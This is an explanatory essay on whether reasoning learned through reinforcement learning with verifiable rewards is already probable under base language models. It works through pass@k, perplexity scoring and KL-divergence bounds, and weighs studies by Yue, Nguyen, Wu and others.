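# Is the reasoning of RL-trained language models already likely under their base models?

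## The claim to be tested and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a computer can check, mainly in mathematics and programming. The model writes several attempts at each problem, a program marks them right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. Developers of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 rely on it heavily, and it raises test scores a great deal. Researchers disagree about whether the model acquires new ways of reasoning or learns to produce reliably what it could already produce occasionally.

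In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University argued for the second reading in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RLVR and concluded that the training adds no fundamentally new reasoning. Readers need a few technical terms to judge that conclusion.

### How a model assigns probabilities and produces responses

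A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a problem $x$ and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A response is one complete output, reasoning and final answer together. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

$$P(Y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

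Sampling means drawing one token at random according to these probabilities, appending it and repeating until the response ends or reaches the token limit. Each run can give a different response. Two settings usually narrow the draw. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely, and a top-p setting of 0.95 keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities total at least 95%. In their main comparisons, Yue and colleagues sampled from both models at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, with a token limit of 16,384.

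The product shrinks quickly with length. If each of 200 tokens has probability 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 7 in ten billion, even though no single token is surprising. Researchers therefore often use a per-token average, usually perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A lower perplexity means that the model gives the tokens higher probability on average.

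### Base models and RLVR

The base model is the model from which RL training started, and the RL model is the model that RLVR produces from it. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token over a huge body of text, and base models have often had further training as well. For mathematics, Yue and colleagues started from purely pretrained models, mainly Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. For code, they compared RL models with two other kinds of starting point: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, which its developers had also trained on example requests and answers (instruction tuning), and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which had learned from responses written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 (distillation). They chose these because open projects find RLVR on a raw pretrained model unstable and less effective for code. But DeepSeek-R1 was itself trained with reinforcement learning, so a strategy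 that appears in the model distilled from it need not come from pretraining.

In its simplest form RLVR gives a response a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not, and adjusts the model to raise the average reward. The algorithm in most of the experiments is GRPO, group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It samples a group of responses to the same problem and scores each one against the group:

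$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

If two responses out of eight are correct, each correct one scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in responses with a positive score and lowers the probability of those in the other responses.

If none of the eight responses is correct, all the rewards are equal and the problem contributes no signal in that round. RLVR can only reinforce what the model happens to sample, which is a good reason to expect something like Yue and colleagues' result. It doesn't prove the result, because the model changes during training, and a half-trained model may sample a response that the base model would practically never produce.

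### Pass@k

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. Pass@1 is average accuracy. With a large $k$, the measure is closer to what a model can do at all, given many attempts. It comes from work on code generation, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives an example of why $k$ matters. On one of its problems, a single sample from the model Codex-12B passes the tests with probability 0.005, so a hundred independent samples would include at least one success about 39% of the time.

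Drawing exactly $k$ responses and looking for a correct one gives a noisy estimate. The same paper therefore draws a larger number $n$ per problem, counts the correct ones $c$, and computes

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over problems. The fraction is the chance that $k$ responses picked from the $n$ are all wrong. With 10 responses, 2 of them correct, 56 of the 120 possible sets of three contain no correct answer, so the estimate of pass@3 is 0.53.

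Yue and colleagues use this estimator and set $n$ to the largest $k$ on each curve, typically 128, 256 or 1,024. When $k$ equals $n$, the formula gives 1 if any response was correct and 0 otherwise. The estimate at the right-hand end of the curve, the part their argument relies on most, therefore doesn't benefit from the averaging.

Another objection to pass@k is that a model can produce any proof given enough attempts, because every possible text has some probability before any top-p cutoff. Yue and colleagues answer this on the paper's project page. Random typing would produce a given response of length $L$ with probability of about $1/V^L$, where the vocabulary size $V$ is about 30,000 tokens and $L$ exceeds 200, which is too unlikely ever to be observed. With millions of samples, RL might find a correct answer that has a chance of 1 in 10,000 or 100,000, but it almost certainly won't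 find one at 1 in 10 billion. So "the base model can solve this problem" means little without a stated sampling budget, which is the number of responses drawn per problem. The problems that a model solves at a stated budget form its solved set.

### What Yue and colleagues found

One of their experiments shows the puzzle well. They took Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, kept those with automatically checkable answers, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 of them and held back 821 for testing. These are the results on the test problems, in percent:

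| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| after 150 steps of GRPO | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| after 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| after 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After 150 steps, the RL model is right two and a half times as often as the base model on a single attempt, but it has no advantage when both models get 256 attempts. With further training, the second column falls, although we would expect it to rise too if RLVR had taught the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

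The fall from 69.1 to 68.3 is only about seven problems out of 821, and three of the other five algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried (PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++) finished very slightly above the base model on the same test. GRPO at 150 steps also finished a point above the base model on MATH500, an easier set. None of the algorithms made any real gain at 256 attempts. The loss of coverage is clearer after long training and on some other benchmarks. On Minerva, for example, the 32-billion-parameter base model beats its RL version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Part of the pass@1 gain may not come from better reasoning, since Yue and colleagues note that base models without worked examples in the prompt often produce badly formatted or nonsensical output.

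They add two pieces of evidence. The base model solves nearly every problem that the RL model solves, and it gives low perplexity to the RL model's responses. They conclude from all the evidence that the RL model's reasoning paths are "already included in the base models' sampling distribution", and that its abilities originate from the base model and are bounded by it.

### Why the result drew attention

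In games, reinforcement learning has taken programs well past their starting point. In the slides for their talk at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, Yue and colleagues cite the 37th move of the Go program AlphaGo, a strategy the program found on its own, and ask whether language models have had an "AlphaGo moment" yet. If RLVR only turns pass@k into pass@1, it can solve roughly the problems the base model can already solve in a few hundred attempts, and solving harder ones will take better pretraining, distillation from a stronger model or a different kind of RL. Yue and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves, but insist that RLVR remains very useful in practice.

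NeurIPS (2025) made the paper a runner-up for its best-paper award, and the selection committee called it a "critically important negative finding" about a widely accepted assumption. Yue and colleagues state the result more cautiously than the committee did. On the project page, they deny claiming that RL cannot take reasoning beyond the base model ("not making such a strong claim") and say that larger models and more data could change the outcome. In the talk, they likewise limit the conclusion to current RLVR in the open-source community, although they report that it also held in a preliminary check on Magistral-medium, a June 2025 model that they describe as near-frontier.

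Other groups have also seen the crossover. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B on the AIME 2025 competition problems with up to 1,024 attempts per problem, and the base model gradually overtook a version trained with GRPO as the number of attempts grew. The paper also proposes a modified training method that does better at large $k$, so the crossover may come from common training recipes rather than from RL itself.

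### Three claims that need separating

Discussions of this work tend to run together three statements:

- (a) The base model can solve the problems that the RL model solves.
- (b) The RL model's responses are probable under the base model.
- (c) The strategies in those responses originated in pretraining.

Here, a strategy is a way of solving a problem that many differently worded responses can share. Pass@k and comparisons of solved sets provide evidence about (a), while perplexity and other measures of likelihood provide evidence about (b). Neither kind of measurement tests (c) directly. That would require examining the pretraining text, or varying it and seeing what changes.

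One of these claims can be true when another is false. Suppose the base model solves a counting problem by listing every case and the RL model solves it with a formula. Then (a) holds because both solve the problem, but that doesn't show that the base model would ever write down the formula. Or suppose a task has twenty steps, and the base model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It completes the task about once in a million attempts. RLVR on shorter tasks might make every step reliable. The RL model would then solve a problem that the base model wouldn't solve in any practical number of attempts, so (a) would be false for practical purposes, but (c) would be true because the skills came entirely from pretraining.

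The step from (b) to (c) is the easiest to take without noticing. Perplexity is computed from the probability the base model gives each token of the RL model's response, given all the tokens before it. The base model may therefore assign high probability to every continuation of an approach that it would hardly ever begin. If the "base model" has been instruction-tuned or distilled, even a strategy it often uses unaided may come from that training rather than from pretraining. Yue and colleagues' claim that the RL model's abilities "originate from" the base model goes beyond what (a) and (b) establish, so it needs a separate argument.

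### Earlier observations

Both measurements had precedents. *DeepSeekMath*, the paper that introduced GRPO, compared its 7-billion-parameter model before and after RL on two mathematics benchmarks. Single-answer accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. Accuracy by majority vote over $K$ responses also rose, but pass@K did not. The paper's explanation was that RL had made correct answers appear more reliably without improving "fundamental capabilities". It suggested that this might be because the RL stage reused questions from instruction tuning and used a simple sampling method with little exploration. The evidence is narrower than Yue and colleagues' because the starting model was instruction-tuned and the reward came from a learned scoring model instead of an automatic check.

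*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) supports the view that a tuned model's outputs are already likely under its base model. It compared a pretrained model with the chat assistant tuned from it. The tuned model answered 1,000 requests, always choosing its most likely token, and the researchers checked how the pretrained model ranked that token at each position. The pretrained model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and the openings of safety disclaimers. Lin and colleagues concluded that the knowledge in the answers comes predominantly from pretraining.

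In their own example, the pretrained model could answer a question fluently once it was given the opening "Thank you for asking! The". Without such help, they report, pretrained models tend to repeat the question or make up new ones. A pretrained model can therefore show high agreement along text it didn't write, yet behave very differently when it starts from nothing. Chat tuning also differs from RLVR, and polite openings are poor evidence of where a proof idea comes from. *The Imitation Game* (2026) later applied the method to models trained with GRPO and found that GRPO disturbed the original token distribution substantially less than supervised fine-tuning did.

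All of these comparisons need access to the base model. Pass@k requires sampling hundreds of responses per problem from it, and perplexity requires the probabilities it assigns to text it did not generate. Developers of commercial reasoning models seldom offer either, so the evidence comes almost entirely from open models. The largest model in Yue and colleagues' paper has 32 billion parameters.

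## Scoring the RL model's solutions with the base model

A language model can compute the probability of any text in a single pass, including text it would rarely generate. Researchers use this to test whether the RL model's responses are probable under the base model. The test needs only a few responses per problem, so it takes much less compute than pass@k.

### How to compute the score

The procedure has four steps:

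1. Pick some problems and sample several responses to each from the base model and from the RL model, with the same prompt and sampling settings.
2. Give the base model a problem followed by one of the responses, as fixed text. The base model generates nothing here. At each position, record the log-probability it gives to the token that actually comes next.
3. Average these values over the response, change the sign and exponentiate. The result is the perplexity.
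4. Do this for every response from both models, and compare the two sets of scores problem by problem.

For a scoring model $m$, a problem $x$ and a response $Y$ of $T$ tokens, the formula is

$$\mathrm{PPL}_m(Y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_m(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

The response can come from $m$, from another model or from a person. Suppose the problem is "How many eggs are in 3 rows of 4?", the response is "So 3 × 4 = 12", and the base model gives its six tokens these (invented) probabilities:

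| | So | 3 | × | 4 | = | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Negative log | 1.61 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The negative logs add up to 2.49, so their average is 0.415 and the perplexity is $e^{0.415} \approx 1.51$. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the base model was certain of every token, and a perplexity of 2 would mean that it was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. More than 90% of the total comes from the first two tokens, because the rest are easy to predict once the response has reached "3 ×".

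No fixed threshold separates low perplexity from high, because perplexity depends partly on the problem. Some problems lead to long stretches of routine algebra, which any competent model predicts well. The RL model's responses are therefore usually compared with the base model's own responses to the same problem, with the base model scoring both. If the RL model's responses score within the range of the base model's own, the base model predicts them about as well as it predicts its own. Pooling scores across problems can hide whether they do, because the scores for an easy problem may all be lower than those for a hard one.

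### Yue and colleagues' experiment

Yue and colleagues drew two problems at random from AIME24, the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. They sampled 16 responses to each problem from Qwen2.5-7B and 16 from the version of it that the SimpleRL-Zoo project trained with GRPO. They added eight responses from OpenAI's o1 as an outside reference and scored the responses with the base model.

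The base model's perplexities for the RL model's responses closely match the lower part of the range for its own responses, so it predicts them about as well as it predicts its own more predictable responses. Yue and colleagues take this to mean that the base model is highly likely to generate such responses, although a response can have a low average perplexity per token and still have a tiny probability as a whole. Their summary extends the conclusion to all the reasoning paths the RL model uses.

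The experiment covers two problems, 32 responses from the RL model and a single pair of models, which is little data to support a claim about "all". Yue and colleagues plot the distributions without listing the values. They also don't say whether they kept only correct responses, which matters because models of this size get most AIME problems wrong on a given attempt. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, report only 28% accuracy on AIME 2024 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related model specialised in mathematics, after GRPO training. If most of the 32 responses were wrong, the experiment shows that the RL model's typical writing is predictable to the base model, but it is much weaker evidence about the RL model's correct solutions, which the argument depends on.

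The o1 responses help address a different concern, that the base model might give low perplexity to any fluent mathematics. The comparison is awkward, though, because OpenAI hides o1's full reasoning from users. These eight responses are presumably finished write-ups, while the Qwen responses contain all the working.

Using the same sampling settings for both models doesn't make the comparison equal either, because at temperature 0.6 the RL model's output varies much less than the base model's. Yue and colleagues measured entropy, a model's average uncertainty about the next token, on AMC23, another set of competition problems. The RL model's entropy was 0.22 at temperature 0.6, and they had to raise its temperature to 0.9 to reach 0.47, roughly the base model's level. A model that nearly always picks its most likely token tends to write text that a closely related model also predicts well.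 We could lower the scores without any training by sampling the base model at a lower temperature or by power sampling, which sharpens its distribution over whole responses.

The low perplexity is roughly what we'd expect if RLVR had mainly made the base model less random, which is how Yue and colleagues interpret it. But an RL model could get the same perplexity if it had learned one or two rare, decisive steps and wrote everything else more predictably. Yue and colleagues matched the two models' entropy when they compared pass@k. Matching it when measuring perplexity would show how much of the low perplexity comes from reduced randomness alone.

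### Perplexity during training

Nguyen and colleagues applied the measurement to far more problems and tracked it during training. They trained small Qwen2.5-Math and Llama models with GRPO for 500 steps on about 40,000 mathematics problems. For the perplexity analysis, they sampled 16 responses per problem on the AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH500 and Minerva benchmarks.

Nguyen and colleagues measured the perplexity of each model's responses under the other model. As training goes on, the RL model's responses get lower perplexity under the base model, while the base model's responses get higher perplexity under the RL model. Perplexity also rises for the base model's correct responses, and is even higher for them than for the full set. They conclude that RLVR concentrates the model on whatever was already most likely under the base model, whether or not it is correct.

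A small calculation shows how both trends can come from concentration alone. Suppose there are three ways to start a problem. The base model picks them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the RL model with probabilities 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. These are the average negative log-probabilities of the starts:

| Who picks the start | Who scores it | Average |
|---|---|---|
| base model | base model | 0.90 |
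| RL model | base model | 0.56 |
| base model | RL model | 1.46 |

The base model assigns higher probability to the RL model's choices than to its own, and the RL model assigns much lower probability to the base model's choices than it did before RL training. RL training has not introduced a new approach. The calculation is the same if the first approach is wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues explain the concentration by the way these algorithms learn. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the expected update from a response $y$ is proportional to

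$$\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y) = \pi_\theta(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the model's current probability of producing it. A correct response that the model rarely writes therefore gets a small push on average, and a common one gets a large push. They checked this in a toy problem with 50 possible actions, two of them correct, starting from a distribution that already favoured a few actions. After ten updates, ordinary supervised training on both correct actions had made them equally probable. The policy-gradient method had shifted probability towards the one that started ahead. A toy with 50 actions leaves out a great deal of what happens in a language model, but it does show that falling perplexity needs no special explanation.

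They also compared the problems on which RLVR raised accuracy most with those on which it lowered accuracy most. Correct solutions had low perplexity from the start where accuracy rose, and high perplexity where it fell. This suggests that likelihood under the base model helps predict where RLVR will raise accuracy. The AIME results are weak evidence for this, because the groups contain only three problems each on the two AIME sets, against 64 each on MATH500 and Minerva. Selecting the largest rises and falls also brings in problems whose accuracy changed by chance.

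This is better evidence than Yue and colleagues' two problems, and it supports the same conclusion. It also shows that RLVR makes much of the base model's output less likely, including correct solutions, which their snapshot couldn't show. However, the trends appear only in plots, so it's hard to tell how large they are or how much they vary between problems.

### Scoring solutions from other models

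Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, scored solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rather than by the base model or the RL model. Their RL model, ProRL-1.5B, came from an unusually long RLVR run. The base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, is distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rather than purely pretrained. They grouped the problems by which of these two small models could solve them. The table lists the perplexity under the base model first, then under ProRL.

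| Who solves the problem | Solutions from | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| base model only | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.24 → 1.39 | 1.17 → 1.25 |
| base model only | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.70 → 2.12 | 1.51 → 1.83 |
| ProRL only | DeepSeek-R1 | no data | 1.41 → 1.28 |
| ProRL only | Claude Sonnet 4 | no data | 1.65 → 1.38 |
| neither | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.82 → 2.20 | 1.62 → 1.94 |
| neither | Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.76 → 14.91 | 5.98 → 9.55 |

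This comparison shows whether RLVR made a stronger model's solution more or less likely. Yue and colleagues instead checked whether the RL model's own solutions were likely under the base model.

After RLVR, good solutions became less likely on base-only problems and more likely on RL-only problems. On the base-only problems, the perplexity of Claude's solutions rose from 1.70 to 2.12, which means that the typical (geometric mean) probability of a token fell from about 0.59 to 0.47. So changes in the likelihood of good solutions do seem to go along with which problems RLVR loses and gains, as we'd expect if likelihood is related to solving problems.

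Claude's solutions have a perplexity of 1.65 under the base model on the OlympiadBench problems that only the RL model solved, and 1.70 on AIME 2024 problems that the base model did solve. These values are close, so we can't tell from a perplexity in this range whether the base model will find a solution.

The groups are also very small. Wu and colleagues' counts of solved problems for this pair of models imply that only three AIME 2024 problems are base-only, and they list only three RL-only problems on OlympiadBench. They also list two RL-only problems on AIME 2025, but the perplexity results have no entry for that group, so the two analyses may not group problems in exactly the same way. I would not put much weight on any single row.

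### Perplexity also measures style

On the AIME 2024 problems that neither small model solves, DeepSeek-R1's solutions have a perplexity of 1.82 under the base model, while Claude's have a perplexity of 8.76. The gap is probably due in part to the base model's training on DeepSeek-R1's writing, which makes that phrasing more predictable. Phrasing can't explain all of it, because the gap is much smaller on the problems that the base model does solve (1.24 against 1.70). Claude may also use less familiar methods on the hardest problems, or skip more steps, but perplexity alone can't separate these explanations.

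In the egg example, changing one word can raise the perplexity without changing the response's arithmetic. Suppose the response starts with "Hmm" instead of "So", the base model gives "Hmm" a probability of 0.01, and the other five probabilities stay the same. The perplexity then rises from 1.51 to 2.49.

Duo, Li and colleagues (2026) explicitly use perplexity to measure style in *JudgeRLVR*. To make reasoning shorter and more direct, they first trained a model to judge whether given solutions were correct, then used ordinary RLVR to train it to solve problems. They started from a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B that they had already fine-tuned on worked reasoning, and kept a fixed copy of it as the scorer. At each training step, they sampled ten outputs and averaged their perplexities under this copy. The average stayed flat under ordinary RLVR and rose noticeably during the judging stage. They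 interpreted the flat average to mean that the model's style stayed close to the starting model's, and the rise to mean that its style shifted.

Yue and colleagues treat low perplexity under the starting model as evidence about reasoning paths, while Duo and colleagues treat almost the same quantity as evidence about wording. Both readings are possible because perplexity reflects everything that makes a token more or less expected, and neither experiment isolates one cause. In Duo and colleagues' judging stage, the model writes critiques, so if the sampled outputs were critiques, the rise in perplexity may partly reflect the change of task. The flat line for ordinary RLVR is also less informative than it looks. That training raised average accuracy on their mathematics benchmarks only from 74.0% to 76.1%, so there was little new reasoning to detect.

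In one of their examples, two models use the same strategy but write in different styles. The problem is to convert the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates. The model trained with ordinary RLVR computes the radius, notes that the point lies on the positive vertical axis, and gives the angle as π/2. It then checks the result, considers angles that would be wrong, and remarks on radians and degrees. The JudgeRLVR model does the same computation in a few short sentences. A scorer trained mostly on one style could give these responses quite different perplexities, and that difference would not be evidence of where the method came from.

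Style may also account for part of Nguyen and colleagues' result. The Qwen2.5-Math models sometimes reason by writing Python code and sometimes in ordinary language. During RLVR they moved almost entirely to ordinary language, which had been more accurate than code on AIME and MATH500 but less accurate on Minerva. Once the RL model has nearly stopped writing code, it will assign low probability to any code-based response from the base model, at least at the point where the code begins. Some of the rise in perplexity could therefore reflect a change of format, though giving up code also changes how the model solves problems, not just its style. Scoring code responses and ordinary-language responses separately would show how much of the trend remains within each.

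ProRL also writes shorter responses than its base model, averaging 6,479 tokens rather than 10,422 across Wu and colleagues' mathematics benchmarks. That difference alone may lead it to assign a lower probability to a long solution from another source.

### Choices that change the result

The prompt comes before the response, so it affects the probability that the base model gives to every token in the response. Yue and colleagues sampled from both models with the prompt used in RL training, which the base model had not been trained on. The prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning and a final answer in a box, and it includes no worked examples. Adding a few in the same format would probably lower the base model's perplexity on the RL model's responses, mostly by making the layout more predictable.

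Wu and colleagues had a related problem on Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles. The base model's answers often failed to match the format that the checker expected, while ProRL, which had trained on these puzzles, generally followed it. They had to clarify the instructions and accept more forms of answer to compare the two models fairly. Perplexity scoring has no such correction, so an unfamiliar answer format raises the score. Trying several prompts would show how much a result depends on format.

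Temperature affects scoring as well as sampling. If two possible tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, they have probabilities of about 0.91 and 0.09 at temperature 0.6. Scoring at the lower temperature therefore favors responses that follow the base model's preferences and penalizes those that depart from them. With a top-p cutoff, a response that contains even one excluded token has zero probability and infinite perplexity.

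Researchers normally score with the raw probabilities, at temperature 1 and without a cutoff, which avoids infinite values. But these probabilities differ slightly from the ones used to sample solutions for the pass@k results. Yue and colleagues don't state the scoring temperature for their perplexity experiment, so a replication would have to try more than one.

The score also depends on which tokens are averaged. Wu and colleagues score only the reasoning tokens. Many reasoning models end with a summary of their work, which is easy to predict because the results already appear in the reasoning. If 200 tokens of reasoning have an average negative log-probability of 0.5, their perplexity is 1.65. Adding a 100-token summary with an average of 0.05 lowers the perplexity of the whole response to 1.42. Repetition within the reasoning has the same effect, so a rambling response can have a lower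 perplexity than a concise one that uses the same idea.

The average perplexity of a set of responses depends on how it is calculated. Nguyen and colleagues take the mean of the responses' perplexities, which gives a lot of weight to responses with unusually high perplexity. For example, three responses with perplexities of 1.2, 1.2 and 6 have a mean of 2.8, but averaging their logarithms and then exponentiating gives 2.05. Yue and colleagues report the whole distribution, which avoids this problem and shows whether a few responses have much higher perplexity than the rest. Those few could be the most interesting, since a new strategy might appear in only a small share of the RL model's responses.

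To test whether RL produces new reasoning, researchers should separately compare the RL model's correct responses with the base model's correct responses to the same problem, where the base model has any. The RL model's wrong responses are a useful control because they share its habits of wording and layout. If its right and wrong responses have similar perplexities under the base model, perplexity probably reflects how the RL model writes more than whether it has found a solution.

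The o1 responses differ from the RL model's in wording, length, layout and probably method, so any of these could explain a gap between their scores under the base model. To separate style from reasoning, a third model could rewrite o1's solutions in the base model's usual style, keeping every mathematical step, and the base model could score both versions. The difference between the two scores would estimate the effect of style. Any remaining gap between the rewritten solutions and the base model's own would be better evidence that o1's reasoning is unfamiliar to the base model.

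## What a low perplexity implies about sampling

Yue and colleagues infer that the base model would often sample responses like the RL model's because those responses have low perplexity under the base model. Even if an experiment removed every difference in style and the perplexity stayed low, this inference could fail, because perplexity is a per-token average and a response with low perplexity can still be sampled rarely. The worked examples in this section use invented numbers unless the text names a source.

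Suppose a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is flipped 1,000 times. The most probable single sequence is all heads, with a perplexity of 1/0.6, or about 1.67, compared with about 1.96 for a typical sequence. But the probability of all heads is only about 1 in $10^{222}$, so nobody will ever see it. Each sequence with about 600 heads is even less probable, but there are so many of them that together they account for nearly all the probability.

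### Randomness and distance from the base model

Draw responses $Y$ from the RL model and score them with the base model. The average log-loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log P_{\text{base}}(Y)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log P_{\text{RL}}(Y)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P_{\text{RL}}(Y)}{P_{\text{base}}(Y)}\right]$$

The first term on the right is the RL model's entropy, which measures how random its responses are. The second is the KL divergence, the average log of the ratio of the RL model's probability to the base model's. Dividing each term by the average response length gives per-token values in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Exponentiating the per-token loss gives the perplexity, if we ignore differences in length between responses.

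| Responses from | Entropy per token | KL per token | Base model's log-loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| base model | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.49 |
| RL model | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.22 |

In this example, the RL model's responses have lower perplexity under the base model than the base model's own responses do. But over 1,000 tokens the KL divergence adds up to 100 nats, so a typical RL response is $e^{100}$ (about $10^{43}$) times less probable under the base model than under the RL model. The perplexity of the RL responses would stay below that of the base model's own responses until the KL divergence reached 0.30 nats per token, or 300 nats per response. So when RLVR has also made the output less random, a low perplexity puts only a loose upper limit on the KL divergence between the models.

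Wu and colleagues measured token entropies that give a rough idea of how large the KL divergence could be. Across five mathematics benchmarks, AceReason-7B averages 0.23 nats per token, against 0.37 for the distilled model from which its RL training started. Its responses average about 7,000 tokens, so with a difference of 0.14 nats per token, the KL divergence could approach 1,000 nats per response before the distilled model assigned these responses a higher perplexity than its own. This is only an upper limit on what the perplexity would allow, and it is rough because Wu and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.6, while the identity above requires the entropy of the distribution that produced the samples.

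However, entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 in ProRL-1.5B and from 0.18 to 0.29 in DAPO-32B, an RL model trained from Qwen2.5-32B. If entropy also rises at temperature 1, both models' responses must have higher average log-loss under their base models than the base models' own responses do, since KL divergence is never negative. RLVR would then not always produce responses with low perplexity, and the result from Yue and colleagues' pair of models may not carry over to these two.

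### One improbable step in a long response

Because perplexity averages over tokens, it can also barely rise when a response contains a decisive step that the base model is very unlikely to take. Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens, and the base model gives 999 of them a probability of 0.9 each and the remaining one a probability of one in a million. The perplexity is 1.126, compared with 1.111 if all 1,000 tokens had a probability of 0.9. With 10,000 tokens and one such unlikely token, it would be 1.113.

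If the base model can only start the strategy by producing the rare token, it will use that strategy at most about once in a million attempts. The perplexity is still about the same as if every token had a probability of 0.888.

The improbability can also come from several moderately unlikely tokens, none of them surprising on its own. Suppose the strategy depends on ten single-token choices, the base model makes each correctly with probability 0.2, and the other 990 tokens each have probability 0.9. The perplexity of the whole response is 1.128, but the base model makes all ten choices correctly only about once in ten million attempts.

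*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about copying strings of zeros and ones. Suppose a transformer of a common kind, always choosing its most likely next token, can confidently copy every initial stretch of some endless string. Then for every sufficiently long stretch, there is another string of the same length that the model copies incorrectly, even though that string's log-perplexity is about as low as the stretch's, or lower. If the model copies the original string with certainty, the log-perplexity of the string it gets wrong approaches zero as the length grows.

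Veličković and colleagues tested this with a string of zeros and the same string with its last digit changed to a one. In a small transformer and in Google's Gemma 3 4B, the log-perplexities of the two strings moved closer together as the strings grew, while the probability of copying the final one collapsed. The Gemma results were noisier, partly because the model sometimes predicted the end of its answer too early. They criticize using perplexity to choose between models rather than the argument about RLVR. But their proof depends mainly on averaging, as they point out, so the same weakness affects any test that scores a long solution by averaging over its tokens.

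Later work still uses perplexity to look for new strategies. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a training method meant to encourage exploration, hypothesizes that newly discovered ways of reasoning appear as high-perplexity outliers under the base model. It tested this on two AIME geometry problems, with 64 responses from each model. Models trained with the new method produced more high-perplexity responses than models trained with ordinary GRPO, which the paper interprets as access to less common reasoning. However, perplexity may miss a new strategy that depends on one rare step, and an ordinary strategy may appear as an outlier because of unusual wording.

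### The probability of a strategy

The base model can also give each response a tiny probability without the strategy being new. In the first example, a typical RL response has a probability of about $e^{-100}$ even under the RL model that wrote it. We need the total probability of all the responses that use the strategy. If there are $e^{195}$ such responses and the base model gives each a probability of $e^{-200}$, it will use the strategy with probability $e^{-5}$, or about once in 150 attempts.

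*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that, in a fairly general setting, about $e^{\text{KL}}$ samples from one distribution are necessary and sufficient to estimate an average under another, when each sample is weighted by the ratio of its two probabilities. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates their error bounds, which depend on how often the log-ratio strays far from its mean, so the cutoff is sharp only when that rarely happens. With a KL divergence of 100 nats, reconstructing the RL model's behavior by reweighting base-model samples would take about $e^{100}$ samples, which is hopeless. Solving the problem may be much easier, because it takes only one correct response and the wording doesn't matter.

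A small KL divergence does guarantee that the base model uses the strategy with some minimum probability. Let $p$ be the probability that the RL model uses it on a given problem, and $q$ the probability that the base model does. Let $D$ be the KL divergence between their whole responses to that problem. If we keep only the information about whether a response uses the strategy, the divergence cannot increase (this is the data-processing inequality), so

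$$D \geq p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Separating the terms that contain $q$ gives

$$D \geq p\log\frac{1}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1}{1-q} - h(p)$$

where $h(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event, which is at most $\ln 2$. The middle term is never negative, so we can drop it and rearrange:

$$q \geq \exp\left(-\frac{D+\ln 2}{p}\right)$$

Suppose that the RL model uses a strategy 90% of the time and the KL divergence is 5 nats. Then $q$ is at least 0.0018, and 1,000 independent base-model responses would include the strategy with a probability of at least 83%. A small KL divergence is therefore evidence that the base model can reach the strategy. A large one doesn't show whether it can. At 100 nats, the lower bound on $q$ is only about $10^{-49}$, but the base model might still use the strategy 90% of the time if the whole divergence comes from differences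 in wording.

The bound also becomes useless for strategies that the RL model seldom uses. At $p = 0.1$ and a KL divergence of 5 nats, it falls to about $10^{-25}$, so this test could miss a new method that appears in a tenth of the RL model's responses.

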